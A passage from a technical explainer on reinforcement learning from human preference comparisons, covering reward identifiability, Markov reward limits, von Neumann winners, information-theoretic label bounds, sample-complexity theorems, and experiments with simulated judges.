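new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

For example, the Hopper could have a potential of 1 when it is crouching and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the robot gains a point when it crouches and loses it when it leaves the crouch. An attempt that starts and ends upright therefore has the same total reward as before. A clip that starts upright and ends in a crouch has one more point, so comparing clips can reveal the change even though comparing these whole attempts can't.

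With discounting, the added terms cancel over an endless attempt, except for the potential of the first situation. If all starting situations have the same potential, the total reward of every attempt changes by the same amount. Situations that end an attempt must have a potential of 0. This rules out the constant from the maze, which would require the same non-zero potential everywhere, including at the exit.

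The table lists what each kind of comparison leaves undetermined. An impossible step is one that the environment doesn't allow from any situation. An unreachable step is one that the agent can't get to from its starting situations.

| What the judge compares | Answers | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | Bradley–Terry | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole attempts | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
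| Clips of any length | Without error | Rewards of impossible steps; the scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the steps and leaves 0 at 0 |
| Whole attempts | Without error | At least potential shaping with equal potential at every start, the scale, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Gambles over whole attempts | Without error | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start, the scale, and rewards of unreachable steps |

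A judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, for the same reason as in the gamble. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of mistakes measures the distance between two totals. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and won't hold for many other kinds of error.

The result in the first row also relies on comparisons that nobody would ask a person to make. Clips can have any length, including zero, so the judge can compare a single step with an empty clip whose total reward is 0. This fixes the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to the 2017 experiments, in which both clips in a pair had the same length. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of a minimum or maximum clip length to future work.

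Most of the remaining ambiguities make no difference to the agent. It never encounters unreachable steps. Rescaling multiplies every total by the same positive number, and the shaping in the table adds the same number to every total, so neither changes the ranking of policies, even those far from the best. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Shaping can still make a task easier or harder to learn, since it changes when the agent gets its reward.

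Comparisons without error are the exception, because in an environment with random outcomes they can fail to determine the best policy, as in the choice between B and the gamble. The problem would disappear if the judge could compare gambles directly, choosing between "B for certain" and "A or C with equal chance", but two video clips don't present that choice.

Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity, because they may not determine the reward of each outcome. Suppose an expert chooses an action that leads to A or C with equal probability. The choice depends on the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 3 for A and −1 for C explain it as well as a reward of 1 for each. Both explanations lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the expert acted. If the probability of A rises to 90%, however, the action is worth 2.6 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. Skalse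 and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Bradley–Terry comparisons avoid this problem because they separate A from C, but they don't determine the rewards of steps that were impossible during training and may become possible later.

### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

A judge can also give perfectly consistent answers that no reward function of the usual kind fits. Such a function, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation, not on anything that happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching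 Markov reward.

The ranking of trajectories is the closest to what a judge provides. Suppose a robot takes two steps and should use a different leg for each, so the judge prefers left-right and right-left to left-left and right-right. The robot observes which step it is on, but not which leg it used before.

- Left-right must beat left-left. The first step is the same in both, so on the second step the right leg must earn more than the left.
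- Right-left must beat right-right. The first step is again the same, so on the second step the left leg must earn more than the right.

No reward function can satisfy both requirements. If the 2017 method fitted a reward to equal numbers of these comparisons, it would minimize its loss by giving both legs the same reward and predicting 50% for every pair. The loss would stay at 0.69 per comparison however many labels the judge supplied.

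Abel and colleagues give a similar example with policies, in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four that is. If "always north" and "always east" both earn the highest possible total, then north and east are both best actions in every square that both policies visit, and a robot that switches between them in those squares does just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the set of best policies only if it contains every policy that can be formed by choosing from some list of allowed actions in each situation. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because always playing rock would earn just as much.

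Some of the impossible tasks are artificial. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a situation that neither reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, but nobody who watched the agent could tell them apart either.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four situations and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each variation of the environment or task. In nearly every variation, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not a sample of the tasks people care about, so these results don't show how often a practical task has no matching reward.

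Each comparison of two trajectories is a linear inequality in the rewards of their steps, so linear programming, a standard method, can find rewards that satisfy all the comparisons or establish that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The check assumes a finite list of situations and answers without mistakes, so it cannot be applied directly to the labels from a video game.

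The usual remedy is to let the reward depend on more of the past. If the observation includes which leg moved last, rewarding the robot for switching legs solves its problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent neural network, which can take in a whole sequence of observations, for tasks where one observation contains too little information. Longer histories make the reward harder to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. A hand-written Markov reward has the same limitation as a learned one, but with comparisons the judge has conveyed the task correctly, and the information is lost only when a program fits a reward to the answers.

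### Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A group can produce a cycle even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three styles of backflip as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Experiments since the 1960s have also found cycles in individuals' choices.

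Each style wins the same number of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. An agent trained on that reward could learn any of the three, and two thirds of the judges would prefer one of the other two.

Wang and colleagues propose a different goal for such cases, the von Neumann winner. It is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. It may choose at random between several ways of behaving. Formally, it is the policy π that achieves

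max over π of min over π′ of P(an attempt by π is preferred to an attempt by π′)

In the backflip example, the von Neumann winner uses each style a third of the time.

| Agent's style | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A von Neumann winner always exists, and it can differ from the top-ranked option under the Bradley–Terry model even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people prefer X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time, and Y to Z 95% of the time. If every pair comes up equally often, X wins 55% of its comparisons and Y wins 70%. The Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins here, so it puts Y first. X is the von Neumann winner because it beats both alternatives. Without Z, the Bradley–Terry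 model would also put X first, so its ranking of X and Y depends on whether the judges saw Z.

Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner by turning the task into a game between two players. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and tries to produce the attempt the judge will prefer. If only the final result matters, as it might when a robot cleans a kitchen, each player can run an existing learning algorithm designed for rewards that keep changing. The winner of each comparison gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on how much data this needs.

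The drawback is that the von Neumann winner depends only on how often a policy wins, not by how much. Suppose a single reward function does explain the judge's answers, with 10 points for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. A gamble that leads to A 40% of the time and to C 60% of the time averages 2.8 points, so an agent that maximises reward should take it. But the gamble wins only about 47% of comparisons against B, so the von Neumann winner is B. When outcomes are certain and a reward function explains the preferences, maximising reward and finding the von Neumann winner select the same policy. When outcomes are random, one has to decide whether a large gain should make up for more frequent small losses, and the comparisons can't determine the answer.

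### When neither clip is better

Preferences can also depart from a single scale without forming cycles. A judge may be unable to choose between two clips because each is better in a different respect. The 2017 algorithm discards these comparisons along with other "can't tell" answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats such comparisons as evidence of a conflict between objectives.

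In their model, an attempt has a separate score for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The judge can prefer the first attempt, prefer the second, call them equal, or call them incomparable. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the differences between the two attempts in speed and safety. Each answer gets a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four:

- first attempt better: e^((*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2)
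- second attempt better: e^(−(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2)
- equal: e^α
- incomparable: e^(κ|*d*₁ − *d*₂|/√2 + β)

The constants α and β describe how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and κ describes how sensitive the judge is to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Difference in speed | Difference in safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
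|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

An ordinary learned reward would add the two differences in the second row and score the attempts as equally good. The extended model represents one attempt as much faster and the other as much safer.

Researchers have to know the number of objectives beforehand, and the reward is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the right behaviour for very large and very small differences can have a convex loss. A convex loss has no valleys other than the lowest one, so without it a fitting program can get stuck at a poor solution. There is also no longer a single best policy, so training aims for a set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

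Having several objectives also leaves more of the reward undetermined. The model depends only on the sum of the score differences and on their spread. Swapping all the speed scores with the safety scores would therefore change none of the probabilities, and the researchers would have to work out which score is which. With three or more objectives, infinitely many ways of mixing the scores preserve both the sum and the spread. Some of these mixes change which attempts are better on every objective, and even unlimited comparisons under this model couldn't distinguish the mixed scores from the original ones.

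## Theory: how much information comparisons and rewards carry

If a judge prefers whichever clip has the larger total reward, anyone who knows the reward of every step can predict the judge's choice by adding up the rewards in each clip. If the judge sometimes errs, a random number generator can simulate the errors. But nobody can recover the rewards from the choice, because totals of 1.2 and 0.4 lead to the same choice as totals of 100 and 3. Wang and colleagues start from this observation and write that preferences arguably contain less information than rewards.

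Information theory makes the argument exact. The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits that one reveals, on average, about the other. Anything computed from the rewards, with or without added randomness, reveals at most as much about the task as the rewards do:

I(task; label) ≤ I(task; rewards)

This holds if the rewards and the labels come from the same reward function, but in practice they often don't. For example, the written backflip formula only approximates the flip the judge has in mind, so the inequality doesn't apply. A few hundred of the judge's comparisons may therefore be more useful than the complete formula.

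The inequality also does not determine how much of the information a learning program will use. In a simulated test on the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues fitted the learned reward to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. The totals carry more information, but the comparisons worked much better. The researchers suspect the totals were hard to fit because their scale varied widely.

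### Counting the bits in a label

A two-way label carries the maximum of one bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the judge never errs. Allowing "tie" as a third answer raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Errors lower the ceiling. If the judge gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, a two-way label carries at most

1 − *h*(*e*) bits, where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

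If 10% of the judge's answers are random, as the 2017 algorithm assumes, the judge is wrong 5% of the time even on the easiest pair. The binary entropy *h*(0.05) is 0.29 bits, so each label carries at most 0.71 bits. The 900 backflip labels therefore carry at most about 640 bits, rather than the 900 that OpenAI counted.

The labels would carry 640 bits only if every pair were obvious to the judge and the program could predict the judge's choices no better than chance. If the two clips in a pair differ by only 1 point of reward, the judge picks the better one 71% of the time, and the label carries at most 0.13 bits. Nine hundred such labels would carry at most about 116 bits.

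A label can have high entropy and still carry no information about the task. For example, a judge who chooses by tossing a fair coin produces labels with one bit of entropy each, in a sequence that no program can compress. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues more generally that a label from human feedback can be as random as possible and reveal almost nothing about the difference in reward.

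### The written backflip reward in bits

OpenAI published its hand-written backflip reward as six lines of Python. Without line breaks and indents, they contain 193 characters, or 1,544 bits at 8 bits per character. That is 2.4 times the most information the 900 labels could carry at the 5% error rate above. OpenAI didn't make this comparison.

The count depends heavily on how one writes the program. With one-letter names, no spaces and no intermediate variables, a version that gives the same reward for every step fits into 73 characters of Python, or 584 bits, which is below the ceiling for the labels. A more specialised language could make it shorter still, and could even have a single symbol for "backflip". Suppose the designer and the agent had agreed in advance that the reward would be backward spin multiplied by 1 plus a weighted sum of height, motor power and backward speed. The designer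 would only have to send the three weights, which takes 15 bits if each weight has 32 possible values.

A standard theorem limits this freedom. The shortest program for a task in one general-purpose language is longer than the shortest in another by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That length hardly matters for very long programs, but it may well be more than six lines of code, so the limit is too loose to be much use for the backflip.

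The code also relies on knowledge that isn't in it, such as the fact that the eighth number in the simulator's output is the body's rotation speed. Comparisons rely on outside knowledge too. The 4,096 weights between the learned reward's two inner layers take up about 131,000 bits at 32 bits each. The judge of the backflip can supply at most 640 of those bits. The rest come from random starting values, the agent's recorded behaviour and the fitting procedure.

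### A number at every step

A written reward function gives the agent a number at every step, so a game of 50 million steps produces 50 million numbers, or 1.6 billion bits at 32 bits each. But if the function computes these numbers only from what the agent can observe, they carry no more information about the task than the function's code does.

In the version of the backflip reward with three unknown weights, an agent that knew the form of the formula could write down one equation for the weights at each step. Three sufficiently different steps would let it solve for the weights and predict every later reward. The reward stream therefore conveys the same 15 bits about the task whether it lasts three steps or 50 million.

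The long stream of rewards is still useful, because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't work out the formula behind it. They need the goal applied to each new situation, which the program does with very little computation. A learned reward does the same after training on the judge's answers. In the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. The learned reward scores the rest, without adding any information about what the judge wants. If it generalises wrongly to a situation, the agent gets a wrong reward every time it visits that situation.

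Christiano and colleagues estimate that learning a separate reward function cut the human interaction required by a factor of about 1,000. Collecting 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for the same run cost about $25. At 0.71 bits per label, information from the judge cost at least one cent per bit. Because labeling and computing costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

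### How precisely a label measures a gap

Bits measure how well labels distinguish between possibilities. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown number, such as the gap Δ between the total rewards of two clips. It is the average squared slope of the observation's log-probability with respect to that number.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks clip A with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). If Δ increases slightly, ln *q* rises at the rate 1 − *q*, and ln(1 − *q*) falls at the rate *q*. The judge picks A with probability *q* and B with probability 1 − *q*, so the average squared slope is

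*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

The Fisher information that one label carries about the gap between two clips is largest when the clips are evenly matched, where it equals 1/4. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than the inverse of the Fisher information, so *n* labels for the same pair can't bring the variance below 4/*n*. Estimating the gap with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore takes at least 400 labels.

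Suppose someone reports the gap as a number, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *s*. The report has Fisher information 1/*s*², which equals 1/4 when *s* is 2. So at best, a comparison carries as much information about the gap as a number that is typically off by 2 points. That is a large error, since 2 points separate an even match from an 88% favourite.

An exact reward has no error, so a single reading would determine the gap between two clips. But if a person rates the clips separately and each rating has an independent error of more than 1.4 points, the error of the difference exceeds 2 points, and comparing two evenly matched clips is more informative than rating them. Whether comparisons are more informative than ratings therefore depends on how accurately people do each. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores.

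The next table assumes a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The third column shows how much information the judge's answer gives about which clip is better, if both clips were equally likely to be better beforehand and the program knew the size of the gap.

| Gap | Judge picks the better clip | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap | Error of an equally informative number |
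|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 55 |

When one clip is much better than the other, a comparison shows which is better but gives almost no information about the size of the gap. Comparing nearly equal clips gives the most information about the gap, but it takes many labels to find out which clip is better. If the judge compares the same pair repeatedly and the majority decides, it takes about 40 labels to be right 95% of the time when the gap is half a point, and about 170 when it is a quarter of a point.

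A judge who notices only part of the difference effectively shrinks the gap. If the log-odds are βΔ instead of Δ, the information about Δ shrinks with the square of β. Xing concludes that distinguishing a gap of δ from a gap of −δ requires on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels. With β = ½, the half-point gap would also need about 170 labels.

### The minimum number of labels

How many labels does it take to identify a whole reward function? Suppose the right one is among *M* candidates, all equally likely. Naming it takes log₂ *M* bits, and *n* labels supply at most *nI* bits, where *I* is the most that one label can carry. Fano's inequality turns this shortage of bits into a probability of error:

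P(wrong reward function) ≥ 1 − (*nI* + 1) / log₂ *M*

Unless the labels supply nearly as many bits as it takes to identify the reward function, any method will often pick the wrong one, however it chooses its questions or fits the answers.

With about a million candidates, log₂ *M* is 20. To be right at least 90% of the time, a method needs at least 17 bits from the labels. At 0.71 bits per label, that takes at least 24 comparisons. If no two clips differ by more than 1 point, each label carries at most 0.13 bits, and the minimum rises to about 130 comparisons.

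The same bound shows that labels can't determine the weights of a neural network. If each of the 4,096 weights mentioned above had only 32 possible values, specifying all of them would take 20,480 bits, and therefore at least 26,000 labels. A typical robot experiment uses 700. The method can still work because many settings of the weights give useful rewards, and the agent needs only one of them.

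Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of questions, but no method is guaranteed to reach it. To gain close to a full bit from each question, a program has to find pairs of clips where half of the remaining candidates rank one clip higher and half rank the other higher. The agent may not have produced such pairs.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough. Their method is a program called the preference-to-reward interface, which sits between a judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm submits an attempt, the interface returns a numerical reward, as a written reward function would.

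The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one reference attempt by a random policy. When the algorithm queries a new attempt, the interface computes how much more reward each candidate assigns to it than to the reference.

- If the candidates nearly agree, the interface returns that number without asking the judge.
- If they disagree, the judge compares the new attempt with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a gap, returns the gap as the reward, and discards the candidates that fit the answers badly.

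Suppose that the reward is the robot's height at each step multiplied by an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The heights add up to 10 in the reference attempt and 14 in a new attempt. Depending on the weight, the gap in total reward between the two could be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the interface queries the judge. The judge prefers the new attempt 88% of the time, which implies a gap of 2, so the weight must be about 0.5. In the next attempt the heights add up to 12. All the remaining candidate weights give a gap near 1 from the reference, so the interface returns 1 without querying the judge.

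If a reward has one unknown weight, one round of questions reveals a lot about it. A reward with ten unknown weights needs more rounds, because attempts can differ in ten independent ways. The eluder dimension *d* measures this complexity in general. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of attempts in which no attempt's reward can be worked out from the rewards of the earlier ones.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the interface knows the link between gaps and answers, and that the learning algorithm tolerates errors of size *g* in the reward. The agent then needs as many attempts as the algorithm's guarantee requires with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

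*d*² / (α²*g*²)

where α is the smallest slope of the link over the possible gaps. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The agent's amount of experience doesn't appear in it, so a task that takes longer to learn doesn't require more comparisons for that reason alone.

Simpler methods lack this property. Asking the judge about every attempt would make the judge's workload grow with the agent's experience, and training would keep stopping to wait for answers. Learning the whole reward function before training the agent would require attempts covering everything that might matter, and without good existing data, gathering them may be as hard as learning the task.

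The bound on the number of comparisons can still be enormous. In the paper's simplest case, the agent has *N* combinations of situation and action and *H* steps per attempt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on comparisons is *N*/(α²*H*) times the bound on attempts. With 100 combinations, 20 steps and the best possible slope, α = 1/4, this factor is 80. The result shows what the number of comparisons depends on, but not that a few hundred are enough.

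Wang and colleagues also modify one learning algorithm directly instead of placing an interface in front of it. The bound on the number of comparisons then grows as *d* instead of *d*³, but it also depends on the complexity of the environment.

Asking a person to rank several attempts at once also reduces the number of questions. Under the usual statistical model of rankings, one ranking of *K* attempts contains *K*/2 independent comparisons of separate pairs, so the interface needs fewer questions by a factor of about *K*. However, its questions would put several copies of the same two attempts in one ranking, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would judge the copies independently. Counting bits also suggests that the gains are modest. A ranking of four attempts orders six pairs, but it carries at most 4.6 bits because only 24 rankings are possible.

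### Separating labels from experience

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) completely separate the two kinds of data in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without any reward and collects pairs of attempts that differ in as many ways as possible. People then label all the pairs in a single batch, and the agent needs no further labels.

For rewards that are weighted sums of *d* known features, the number of labels grows as κ²*d*²/ε². Here ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward, and κ is the inverse of the link's smallest slope. The number of situations doesn't appear. An earlier method by other researchers collected a label with every pair of attempts, so its labels also grew with the square of the number of situations. With 10,000 situations, 10 actions and 20 features, that extra term is 20 billion. If the largest gap is 1 point,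 the term that remains is about 10,000. (Both numbers omit the same 1/ε² and the factors for the length of an attempt and the size of the features.)

A method that needs few labels can still need a lot of computation. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study language models that receive feedback on their responses. The number of responses that need feedback can stay around *d*²/ε² even if the original model almost never produces a good response. But the number of responses the algorithm must generate depends on how rare the good ones are. If the best policy gives some response a million times more often than the original model does, the lower bound on generated responses can reach about a million. Their main results use numerical rewards, but they write that their algorithms extend readily to preferences.

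### When one attempt is far better than another

Both bounds on the number of labels get worse when attempts differ greatly in reward, because the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve shrinks rapidly. If total rewards lie between 0 and *r*, the gap between two attempts is at most *r*, and

κ = 1/α = 2 + e^*r* + e^−*r*

(Zhan and colleagues write 2*r* in the exponents, but the range of gaps they state gives *r*.) Both bounds on the number of labels grow with the square of κ.

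| Largest gap | Judge picks the worse attempt | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 | 485 million |

This happens because the judge almost always gives the same answer. With a gap of 10, the judge picks the worse attempt about once in 22,000 comparisons, and it takes several such mistakes to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 11.

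Much of this growth comes from comparing very unequal attempts directly. The Fisher bound implies that measuring a gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes at least 88,000 direct comparisons. If the judge instead compares neighbours in a chain with three intermediate attempts, each 2.5 points better than the last, the same precision takes about 910 comparisons in total. The preference-to-reward interface can't use such a chain because it compares every attempt with the same random one, and the gaps grow as the agent improves. The 2017 algorithm compares short clips of the agent's behaviour with each other, which tends to keep the gaps smaller.

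Zhan and colleagues propose comparing single actions. Given a situation and two possible actions, the judge picks the one that leads to the better result if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. The two options then differ only by the reward lost through one wrong action, which may be small even when whole attempts differ by a lot. In a long race, for example, a driver can usually make up for one bad turn. The number of labels still grows exponentially, but with the reward lost through the worst single mistake instead of the reward of a whole attempt. But the judge has to know how perfect play would continue, which is much harder than watching two clips.

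### Rewards for whole attempts

A comparison of two attempts doesn't show how large their total rewards were or which steps earned them. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of losing step-by-step rewards by comparing an agent that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total at the end.

In many environments, an agent loses little by seeing only the total reward for each attempt instead of the reward at every step. This result depends on coverability, which is low if a single broad collection of experience can include whatever any policy would encounter. When coverability is low, an agent that sees only totals needs at most about *H* times as many attempts as the known guarantee for an agent that sees every reward, where *H* is the number of steps. The result also assumes that the agent's function classes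 are rich enough to represent the quantities it has to learn.

Chen and colleagues then replace the totals with Bradley–Terry comparisons and prove a guarantee in which the number of attempts grows in the same way with coverability, the length of an attempt and the required accuracy. But the formula omits a constant that depends on how steeply the judge's answers respond to reward. Since the totals lie between 0 and 1, that steepness is also the largest possible gap in log-odds, so the formula leaves out the dependence that κ measures.

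Some environments are also much harder to learn from totals alone. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. An agent that sees the reward for every step can learn these numbers in about *d*²/ε² attempts, but if it sees only totals, the number of attempts grows exponentially with *d*.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has to find a hidden direction in *d* dimensions. It picks a direction, and *x* measures how well that direction matches the hidden one, from −1 to 1. The first step gives a reward of *x*, plus a bonus if *x* is above 0.5. The second step gives a reward of −*x*. An agent that sees both rewards can find the hidden direction after *d* well-chosen tries, because each second reward reveals one value of *x*. When the two rewards are added, *x* and −*x* cancel, leaving only the bonus. In 100 dimensions, fewer than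 one direction in 250,000 gets the bonus, so an agent that sees only totals would have to guess almost at random.

In this example, comparisons of whole attempts are at least as hard to learn from as total rewards, since anyone who knew the totals could work out the results of the comparisons. Comparisons of single steps would avoid the problem because they don't add the two rewards together. This is a theoretical reason to show judges short clips, which also take less time to watch.

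Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model to the totals first and then exploring as if it were correct. In the worst case, the agent keeps returning to places that reveal nothing about its error, so it never corrects the error, however many attempts it makes. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the estimate of future reward together.

### Demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops

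Comparisons are one of several kinds of feedback that can replace a written reward function. Jeon and colleagues (2020) proposed a common description of these kinds of feedback, which they called reward-rational choice. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × its reward). The set of options depends on the kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to analyse four kinds.

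| Feedback | What the person chooses | What the person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An action at every step | All other actions at that step |
| Comparison | One attempt | The other attempt |
| Correction | An improved version of the agent's attempt | The agent's attempt |
| Emergency stop | Halting and staying in place | Letting the agent continue |

The number of options limits how many bits a choice can carry. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions, a ten-step demonstration is one of about a million possible sequences, so it can carry up to 20 bits. The other three kinds of feedback are choices between two options in this framework, so they carry at most one bit each. This probably understates the information in a correction, because the person also chose that particular improvement from many possible ones.

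Larian and colleagues measure how much each kind of feedback reveals by how many reward functions it leaves possible. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the person never errs, so each choice rules out every set of weights that would make the rejected option better. In a small grid world with two features, five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, followed by five comparisons, then five corrections, then five emergency stops.

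With unlimited feedback, the order changes. Comparisons leave the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations do worse than comparisons because they show only the best behaviour from each starting point. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel to the door, leave it in the garden or drop it in a pond. Every demonstration will show it going to the door, so none will show that the garden is better than the pond. The robot needs to know this if the path to the door is blocked, and it could learn it from a single comparison of the garden and the pond.

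Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller range than each of the other kinds, but their statement is slightly too strong. If an environment allows only two attempts from the same start, demonstrating the better one gives the same information as comparing the two. Comparisons have an advantage only if there is some pair of attempts that the other kind of feedback never contrasts.

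If no attempt in the training environment can touch lava, no kind of feedback on those attempts can show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove that feedback in a second environment can rule out reward functions that unlimited feedback in the first would leave open, provided attempts in the second can differ in ways they couldn't in the first.

The experiments used two sets of 50 simulated grid worlds, with 10 worlds in each set held back to test how well the learned reward carried over. When a program that knew the true reward selected both the training worlds and the feedback, agents trained on any one kind of feedback performed almost perfectly in the held-back worlds. Performance was worse when the same amount of feedback was drawn at random, and in the worlds with lava even emergency stops did better than comparisons. The stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the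 lava, whereas two randomly chosen attempts rarely differed in whether they touched it.

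## Training experiments with simulated judges

Theory can bound the number of labels a method needs, but researchers have to train agents to find out how well they learn from a few hundred. This requires a task with a known reward function and a judge who can answer thousands of comparisons. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a simulated judge, a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. The agent sees only the judge's answers. After training, the researchers compare the true reward it earns with the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

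Christiano and colleagues ran their algorithm with a simulated judge as well as with people. The simulated judge never erred, and it called two clips a tie if their total rewards were equal, though ties never made up a large majority of the labels. Because its answers required no human labor, the researchers could average five runs for each robot task and three for each game. They ran each experiment with human labels only once.

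### Eight robot tasks and seven games

The eight robot tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, Pendulum and Double-pendulum. The judge gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and results varied more between runs.

With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The judge's answers contain no information that the true reward lacks, so any real advantage must come from the form of the learned reward, perhaps because it gives early credit to behaviour that leads to high reward. But the advantage was small and results varied between runs, so five runs per task are weak evidence for it.

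These tasks were also easy in that all eight true rewards are second-degree polynomials of the numbers the agent observes. The researchers note that a simpler method than a neural network could have fitted them.

The games were harder, and the judge gave thousands of labels, including runs with 3,300 and 5,500. (One sentence in the paper gives the counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, apparently repeating the robot experiments.)

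| Game | Result with simulated labels |
|---|---|
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Matched or came close to true-reward training with 3,300 labels |
| *Seaquest*, *Qbert* | Came near it eventually, but learned more slowly |
| *SpaceInvaders* | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| *Breakout* | Never matched it, but scored 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| *Enduro* | Learned poorly, as did the agent trained on the true reward |

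In *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent scores by passing other cars, but it rarely passes any by acting at random. The simulated judge gives no credit for an attempt to pass until it succeeds, so it can't help the agent get started. People credit the attempts too, and their labels trained a better agent than the true reward did.

### Removing parts of the algorithm

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, using 700 simulated labels per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 per run on the games.

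| Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose pairs of clips at random | Robots and games | Better than choosing by disagreement in some tasks |
| Use one network instead of three, with random pairs | Robots and games | Learning curves, without comment |
| Drop the penalty on large weights | Robots and games | Learning curves, without comment |
| Collect labels only at the start | Robots and games | Poor, with some bizarre behaviour |
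| Compare single steps instead of clips | Robots | Much worse for the same number of labels |
| Fit exact totals instead of comparisons | Robots and games | Much worse on robots, mixed on games |

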